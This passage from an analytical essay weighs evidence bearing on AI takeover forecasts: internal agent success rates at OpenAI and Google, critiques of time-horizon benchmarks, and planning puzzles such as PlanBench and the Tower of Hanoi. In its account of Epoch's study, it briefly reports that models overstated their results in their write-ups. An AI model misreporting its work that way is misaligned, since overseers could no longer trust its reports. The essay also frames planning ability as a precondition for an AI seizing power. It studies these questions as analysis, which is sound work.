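The third stage looks a bit stronger. Some of the speed-up in late 2025 seems to have come from AI progress becoming easier, without extra effort from AI. In Davidson's first version of the argument, from 12 November, anyone who denied that AI supplied the extra labour had to conclude that each unit of effort now achieved more, because progress had become faster. The 18 November version adds an exception for cases where hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, this exception applies, and all the stages may be closer to where Davidson put them before November.

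Overall, Davidson updates strongly towards early automation of AI research and moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which "could still go either way". Even if $k$ is below 1, automating research would make AI progress much faster for a time. How far that progress would extend beyond AI research depends partly on how well AI already does work that a program cannot score.

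## AI on real research work compared with the benchmark trend

Benchmark tasks must be gradable, and a large benchmark needs tasks that a program can grade. Most work cannot be graded that way, so critics of the takeover forecasts argue that rising benchmark scores do not necessarily mean rising ability at other work.

A person who does well at one kind of mental work usually does fairly well at others, which is why employers care about exam results. But a language model's benchmark scores can greatly overstate its other abilities, because companies train it intensively on tasks that a program can score, and benchmarks consist of the same sort of task. Edwin Chen, who founded the data company Surge AI, compared a high benchmark score to a child's excellent entrance exam result, which does not guarantee success in the real world. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí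 pochybnosti a rozpaky* repeats the comparison from a Bloomberg story about Google's model Gemini 4 Argon.

Critics who say benchmark scores exaggerate how good AI is at real work can mean two things. Scores and real work may be improving together, in which case forecasts based on scores predict automation too early. Or scores may be climbing while real work barely improves, in which case the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI will automate research, if it ever does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that fits either reading. Between 2023 and 2026, AI passed expert level on many bounded, well-specified tasks, but people kept a decisive advantage in working reliably on long tasks, solving novel problems and knowing the limits of their own knowledge.

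Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had little data for deciding between the two readings. Then OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents succeed at the work the companies' own staff give them.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) examined sessions in which members of the company's research organisation used coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a human would probably need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several task lengths.

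The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, came out in November with a revised method. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

The kind of work mattered even more than its length. The figures below cover 1 August to 18 October. Those for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

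| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves finished models to users | 25% |

Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. These were jobs that people wanted done, not tasks designed as a test, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is barely improving at real work.

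The main reason for caution is that staff choose which tasks to give the agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the figures do not isolate changes in ability. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If four fifths of its tasks are easy, its overall rate is 70%. If staff come to trust it and half of its tasks are hard, the rate falls to 55%, even though the agent's ability has not changed.

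The bias at OpenAI could understate or overstate the agents' improvement. In September the company described researchers delegating longer and higher-level work, which would hide some of the improvement. But researchers also learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them, which would exaggerate it.

The results also depend on whether human help is allowed. The November percentages count only tasks that an agent finished without human intervention. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so excluding those tasks would have cut the number of successes by more than half. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition of an intern includes human direction, so the claim is consistent with its agents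 still failing most half-day tasks on their own.

A classifier can also count failures as successes if it overlooks mistakes in work that looks finished. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, such work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### Many more agents, slightly faster progress

OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than the agents' success rate. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a data note for Epoch AI, Emberson estimates from recent growth that use is doubling about every month.

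OpenAI's models have improved only a little faster than the industry's earlier trend. On the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's figure for frontier models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is about 1.17, compared with 1.9 for the change METR measured at Anthropic.

That comparison is loose because the two versions of the index use different benchmarks and cover different periods, and OpenAI's models score higher on its own version. The estimates also depend on which models a company counts. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also considers a real acceleration consistent with what OpenAI had been saying before its November report.

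A small overall gain is what one would expect if agents speed up only part of the work. Suppose agents make a fraction $f$ of a project $s$ times as fast and leave the rest alone. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If agents do half the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not more than double the overall speed, because the other half would take as long as before. For this reason, OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It names compute as another constraint.

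Choosing what to try is one part of research that people still do. OpenAI asked specialists where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. iXBT reports that staff in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. Staff in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text, had developed some ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another still felt better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention but was not at all sure this would last.

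Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its new model, similarly finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" inside Google DeepMind, meaning that the whole process of building a model has not sped up much. It also finds that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* lists this assessment as one of three new ones in Google's 217-page report.

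Gemini 4 had caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks. According to iDNES.cz, some Google employees doubted that the scores matched what the model could do and complained of uneven results in programming, for example when it built websites and apps. Others thought the company had caught up. If benchmark scores were enough to predict research speed-ups, Google should have seen a larger one. But the report came out with the model's release, so Google may have had too little time with the model for an effect to appear.

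### Naam's comparison

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses the internal data for a direct test of METR's trend. The comparison has four steps.

1. Among the models METR has tested, each extra five points or so on the Epoch index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon.
2. This rule converts a newer model's index score into the horizon it would probably have on METR's tasks:

$$h = h_0 \times 2^{(I - I_0)/5}$$

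   Here $h_0$ and $I_0$ are the horizon and index score of a model that METR has measured, and $I$ is the newer model's score.

3. The companies' figures show at what length of real task the success rate is 80%. Naam puts this at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI.
4. Dividing the converted horizon by the real one gives a ratio of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario the ratio is over 100.

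OpenAI's 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment, because requests are sometimes ambiguous or impossible and agents' tools sometimes break. Without the adjustment, the comparison would be unfair to AI. If a tenth of all requests are hopeless, for example, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam reports that uncertainty about the size of the adjustment changes none of the main conclusions.

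#### Where the factor of 33 comes from

The converted horizons are about 8.8 hours for OpenAI's models and 6.2 hours for Google's. Both figures are extrapolations, because METR has measured nothing that long at 80% success. The longest such horizon Naam cites from METR is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours extended the method using Anthropic's own index and estimated that the most powerful models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

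But the extrapolation explains only a small part of the gap. Using METR's measured four hours instead of the converted figures, the ratio is still 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google.

Whose time is used to measure a task's length probably explains more. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates refer to their own experienced staff, a task they put at 16 minutes would be between 80 minutes and nearly five hours on METR's scale.

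| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's ratio, from converted index scores | 33 | 41 |
| With METR's measured four hours instead | 15 | 27 |
| Naam's ratio, if insiders are 5 times as fast as contractors | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Naam's ratio, if insiders are 18 times as fast | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Naam puts this difference at as much as tenfold and points out that the ratios are well above ten. But a tenfold correction reduces them to only about three and four. The correction is uncertain because it comes from a handful of METR's tasks, and OpenAI's estimates may not be for an insider.

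Human time is also only a rough measure of how hard a task is for AI. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared human time with the least computation any agent needed to solve a task. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, longer tasks generally needed more computation, but individual tasks varied widely around the trend. Two sets of tasks with the same human times can therefore differ substantially in difficulty for AI, and the tasks OpenAI's staff hand over may not resemble METR's.

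#### Is the gap growing?

A constant gap would be a modest problem for the forecasters, because AI performance on real work would still follow the benchmark trend after a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's recent pace or three years at its long-run pace. *AI 2027* predicted some gap, as Naam acknowledges, and one of its two original methods added time for it.

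Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If that continued, adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not correct it.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check with METR's own logistic formula. Each band of task lengths can stand for a single length, 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 for the longer. Since the second is twice the first, the slope of the curve in October is

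$$\beta = \frac{\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}}{\ln 2} \approx 0.66$$

In March it was about 1.0. The slope and either success rate together give the horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
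| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about the pace of progress, depending on the success rate required. At 50% success, AI performance on real work improved at a rate between METR's long-run and recent trends. At 80%, Naam found from the companies' fuller charts that it hardly improved. The agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones.

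The 80% row is less reliable because 16 minutes lies far below both bands. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. The horizon would have been longer even though the agents had done worse, because a steeper curve rises faster towards the short end. The revised method and the changing mix of tasks add further doubt, and four or seven months is a short period from which to project a trend.

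The size of the gap also depends on the chosen success rate. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of about 16 hours on METR's tasks, about seven times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's October models would probably do better than Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, so the true ratio is probably larger, but the contractors' slowness could explain a ratio of seven.

The success rate an AI needs depends on the work. A company can retry a failed experiment if the failure is easy to notice and wastes little time or money, so a 50% success rate may be enough to speed up much of its research. That rate is far too low for work in which a single error has serious consequences. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against claims that AI can replace a research staff than against claims that it makes the staff faster.

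In August the AI Futures Project had also judged the time horizon, the measure Naam attacks, too uncertain to rely on alone, and its November forecast rests mainly on METR's work at Anthropic. Naam's critique therefore has limited bearing on the newest forecast dates. As Naam complains, Anthropic has not published success rates by task length, so outsiders cannot use them to check the agents of the company with the largest reported speed-up.

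### Harder tests from outside the companies

METR had been working on the same weakness, and released its suite of longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November, the day of Naam's post. The models failed to design useful tests of AI systems for METR, which is consistent with OpenAI's data, where agents are good at monitoring a training run but poor at building the environment for one.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. To avoid the limits of automatic scoring, it graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

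GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, much higher than that result suggests. Work can be 82% of the way to an acceptable report and still need an employee to finish it, so a model that passes nothing may already save a good deal of time. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's own capabilities index, so the index doesn't reflect a 17-point difference that matters when choosing between them for Epoch's work.

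The models failed mostly through poor judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference would be a serious fault in a system that does research alone, since it would have to decide which of its own results to build on. Epoch set the standard and graded the work itself, so another employer might have been more lenient.

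In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch tested invention directly by asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

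This is good evidence that strong benchmark scores do not guarantee original research. But it is only one problem, and Epoch picked the human method after it had succeeded. Most human researchers who set out to match it from scratch would presumably fail too. A fairer way to measure the gap would be to give a group of people the same problem and budget.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compares AI with people on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant, human or model, designs experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent runs everyone's experiments, so programming skill does not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, they would have matched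 the best experts less than four months before Opus 5.5's result.

This result challenges critics who think research taste is the part of the job that AI will not learn from checkable tasks. Choosing informative experiments is a large part of that taste. If the advantage holds in real laboratories, it would ease the shortage of compute for experiments as well as save labour.

The results of *TasteVal* and Epoch's October study are compatible because they test different parts of research. *TasteVal* gives participants a question to answer efficiently, while Epoch's study required models to find an idea on their own. OpenAI's staff describe a similar division, in which agents carry out and test ideas that mostly come from people. A company could speed up its research a lot this way without being close to a superhuman AI researcher, which by definition must work without those people.

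The evidence so far supports the milder criticism of benchmarks, that they exaggerate how well AI does unaided work, and counts against the claim that benchmark gains don't carry over to real work. This evidence comes from AI research and closely related work, where companies have the most data and the strongest reason to improve their models. An AI that tried to take power would also have to negotiate with people, mislead them and organise them over long periods, and its success rate at launching training runs is poor evidence of whether it could do so.

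## Block-stacking and Tower of Hanoi tests of planning

An AI that tried to take power would need to plan, so critics of the takeover forecasts often cite experiments in which language models failed at simple planning puzzles. The best-known experiments use toy blocks and the Tower of Hanoi. Most of the models tested are now old, and newer ones do much better.

Researchers in automated planning, a field much older than language models, describe a problem by its states, actions and goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal.

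Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Someone who pursues the two parts of the goal separately gets stuck. Stacking B on C first buries A under both, and putting A on B first traps B under A. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly, from 13 with three blocks to 501 with five and about 59 million with ten. Conventional planning programs search through these possibilities systematically.

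### PlanBench and the renaming test

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on problems like this. It came from the research group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a persistent critic of claims that language models can plan. The main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. The prompt explains the rules in English and gives a solved example, and a program checks the model's plan step by step. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the problems, and an older model, InstructGPT-3, solved 6.8%.

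Even GPT-4's successes might not have come from planning, because its training text contains a great deal about picking things up and stacking them. The group therefore changed "pick up" to "attack", "stack" to "overcome", and an empty hand to "harmony". The rules connecting these words stayed the same, so every problem kept its solutions, and the change would not affect a conventional planner. GPT-4's score fell to 4.3% with these names and to 2% with random strings of characters.

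The renaming was meant to show whether a model works from the stated rules or relies on what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, piecing together an answer from similar text in its training data. In a blog post for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati compared the problem to asking job applicants why manhole covers are round. The question may once have tested analytical reasoning, but now it mostly identifies people who have studied lists of interview questions.

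Renaming also makes a problem harder to read, and a person who had to "overcome" objects to restore "harmony" would probably make more mistakes too. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured this effect by renaming 40 block problems in stages. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40% when none were left, so much of its success did not depend on the familiar vocabulary. Harder reading does not fully explain GPT-4's collapse, because GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the strange words back into block terms.

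Kambhampati's group concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan alone but can be useful alongside other programs. The group proposed having the model suggest a plan, an outside program check it, and the model try again if the check fails.

### How reasoning models changed the scores

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first so-called reasoning model, in September 2024. Reinforcement learning trains such models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on their own benchmark, as reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The table compares it with GPT-4 and with Fast Downward, a conventional planner.

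| 600 problems with three to five blocks | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 34.3% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Misleading names | 4.3% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Random strings | 2% | 37.3% | 100% |

No earlier language model had reached 5% with misleading names. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of a harder set with six to 20 blocks. Of 100 impossible problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a complete, and therefore wrong, plan for 54. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more.

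Fourteen months later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reported a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and they later extended it to newer models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The domains included block-stacking with up to 477 blocks, running an elevator and coordinating planetary rovers. Each language model got one attempt per problem and no tools, while each conventional planner got 30 minutes per problem. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

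| Problems solved, out of 360 | Standard names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an older conventional planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

These results refute the claim that language models cannot solve classical planning problems. Even the best model in the table is now old, since Google has moved on to Gemini 4, and current models probably do better.

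It is harder to tell whether the models solve the problems by planning. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the lower scores on renamed problems as confirmation that the progress comes from world knowledge rather than search. This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1, which solved 41% fewer problems when the names changed, and to some extent GPT-5, which solved 26% fewer. It fits Gemini 3.1 Pro poorly, because that model solved only 6% fewer.

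Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recognized the disguised puzzles. Its written reasoning often identified the original puzzle from its structure in four of the eight domains, but never in the other four. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 where it identified puzzles and from 141 to 134 where it did not. If memories of familiar puzzles had kept the score up, it should have fallen much more in the unidentified domains.

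Kambhampati's group would object to this use of the model's written reasoning. Its position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), argues that such text is not a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer. A model could recognise a puzzle without mentioning it there. The eight domains are also public, so even newly generated problems may resemble ones the developers used in training.

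A model can also score well on some problems with little foresight. In block-stacking, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method works for any number of blocks and requires almost no search. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) makes the related point that the number of problems solved is a poor measure of plan quality. Finding the shortest plan is much harder than finding a valid one, and Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest.

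Some evidence suggests that planning is more than one ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models 1,040 questions about planning problems and looked for patterns in which ones they got right. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it would change. They were hardly better at judging whether a situation can ever be reached, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. Strength in one ability did not make up for weakness in the other. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than frontier models have, so frontier models may not share this weakness.

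### Apple's puzzles

The most widely discussed negative result came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one.
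- In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- The fourth puzzle is a version of block-stacking.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others, giving each model 25 attempts at each level of difficulty. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, and in the Tower of Hanoi the fall began at seven or eight disks.

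Two further findings suggested that the puzzles' difficulty alone did not explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the point where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well short of their output limit. And when the prompt included the complete Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

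### Which replies hold

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argues that the experiments mostly measured how much text a model can or will write. Alex Lawsen wrote the paper largely with the model Claude Opus.

To move $n$ disks, a player has to move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the $n-1$ back on top of it. The number of moves $M$ therefore follows

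$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. Lawsen estimates that each written move uses about ten tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At that rate, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, well within Apple's limit of 64,000, and a full answer exceeds the limit only with 13 or more disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well below 13 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that no answers were cut off in its own Hanoi tests and that token limits were not the main constraint. Apple's revised paper drops the cases above 12 disks.

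Lawsen's fallback argument is that models choose to stop early. Some models did write that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the models also made illegal moves well before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

Occasional errors that add up over many moves are a better explanation. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will finish five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on ten disks, with shuffled labels to rule out memorised solutions, and found that accumulated small random errors fit the fall in accuracy. Apple's team had tried to exclude randomness by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, and the collapse remained.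 But this removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, and the most likely token can still be wrong.

A constant error rate cannot explain all the results, because models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with 10. Still, models did no better when they were given the algorithm, which suggests that they fail mainly through careless errors in carrying out the steps. If so, the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a model can find a plan.

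The objection to the river-crossing puzzle is correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple counted those cases as model failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication by Spanish researchers, makes the same criticism. Apple's revised version omits these cases and points out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models had seen few of them. If so, the result is evidence about training data as much as about difficulty. According to The Decoder, the Spanish team largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed what they mean.

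Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The models therefore knew the method and could express it, but they may have learned it rather than worked it out, because textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi to teach programming for decades. Apple's team defends its ban on programs by saying it wanted to test reasoning, not answers. That is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but the takeover forecasts concern agents that can write and run programs, so a model's unaided ability matters less for those forecasts.

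### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), all the tested models solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at the fourth. In a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level, and none passed the fifth. Newer models still collapsed, but at higher levels of difficulty than older ones.

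In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blamed Apple's results on a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but gave no scores.

Long answers are no longer the barrier they were. GPT-5, released two months after Apple's paper, produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of Corrêa's elevator problems, more than the Tower of Hanoi requires with ten disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built from language models that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The result shows that a well-designed system can keep the error rate extremely low, but completing the puzzle is not evidence of foresight, because each move follows from a simple rule.

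### What a puzzle score can show

Kambhampati no longer disputes that reasoning models can solve hard problems. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times". But Kambhampati still thinks the models do something closer to retrieval than to reasoning, and that their written reasoning works like mumbling to jog one's memory. In Kambhampati's view, Apple found the "inference horizon", the limit on how far a model has learned in training to follow steps, and newer models have pushed it further because they trained on more examples with checkable answers.

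If Kambhampati is right, models should plan less well in domains where developers have few examples and no automatic way to score an answer. The forecasts depend on planning skill carrying over to those domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on renamed problems are some evidence against the retrieval view, since the model handled unfamiliar words and kept most of its score where it showed no sign of recognising the puzzle. But the renamed problems still have complete rules and answers that a program can check, like the problems used to train reasoning models.

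Scores on these tests are weak evidence of whether a system could take over. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solves every PlanBench problem almost instantly, and nobody thinks it could seize power. A low score isn't reassuring either, because most people, including some who can run an election campaign, would make a mistake writing out the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

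The puzzles also involve no other people. The solver knows all the rules and the full starting position, and nothing changes unless the solver changes it. The closest to an exception is PlanBench's replanning test, in which a block moves unexpectedly partway through and the model has to form a new plan. GPT-4 did so in 48% of cases. But the block moves at random, whereas a government or company that discovered an AI's plan would choose the response most likely to defeat it, might conceal that response, and could change the rules by cutting off the AI's access or power supply.

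## Whether general planning ability emerges from scaling

People who expect planning to become general as models grow can cite abilities that nobody aimed for and that appeared only in larger models. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how to interpret this evidence.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) could barely add three-digit numbers, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 billion or more did much better.

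A useful example for defenders of scaling is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved question. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed. Critics who blame planning failures on the design of language models are making a similar argument, which scale alone proved wrong in the case of Word in Context.

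In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. An exact-match test gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
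|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the model in the top row would score zero about nine times in ten and seem to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, and the apparent jump in ability with scale became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the small models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

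Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found, on six tasks, that the loss improved in small models whose accuracy had not changed. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, and some later work supports them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and found that results on four exam and mathematics tests stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exam tests, the threshold remained when they used a continuous score, the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

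Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data, then tested whether the models could add longer numbers than those they had trained on. At some sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. The clusters remained under a continuous score, so they were not produced by the choice of metric. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a forecaster who sees only one model at each size will see a jump.

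Smooth improvement may not be typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as the training loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped late.

The scoring effect also matters for planning outside the laboratory. A researcher can give partial credit for a plan with one fatal mistake, but in practice such a plan often fails completely. If a project needs every one of many steps to succeed, its chance of success follows the right-hand column of the table. Skill can then improve smoothly for years while the practical ability to finish long projects arrives quickly. This is a good reason not to be reassured by today's failures. But it does not show that models will acquire the skill, and none of the tasks in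 this dispute required a long plan in an open-ended setting.

### Why planning might become general

General planning ability could emerge without a sudden jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that many apparently separate abilities arise because larger models learn better from examples in the prompt, helped by training to follow instructions. One general improvement would then show up on many tests. Defenders of scaling need something similar to be true of planning, and this could happen in at least three ways.

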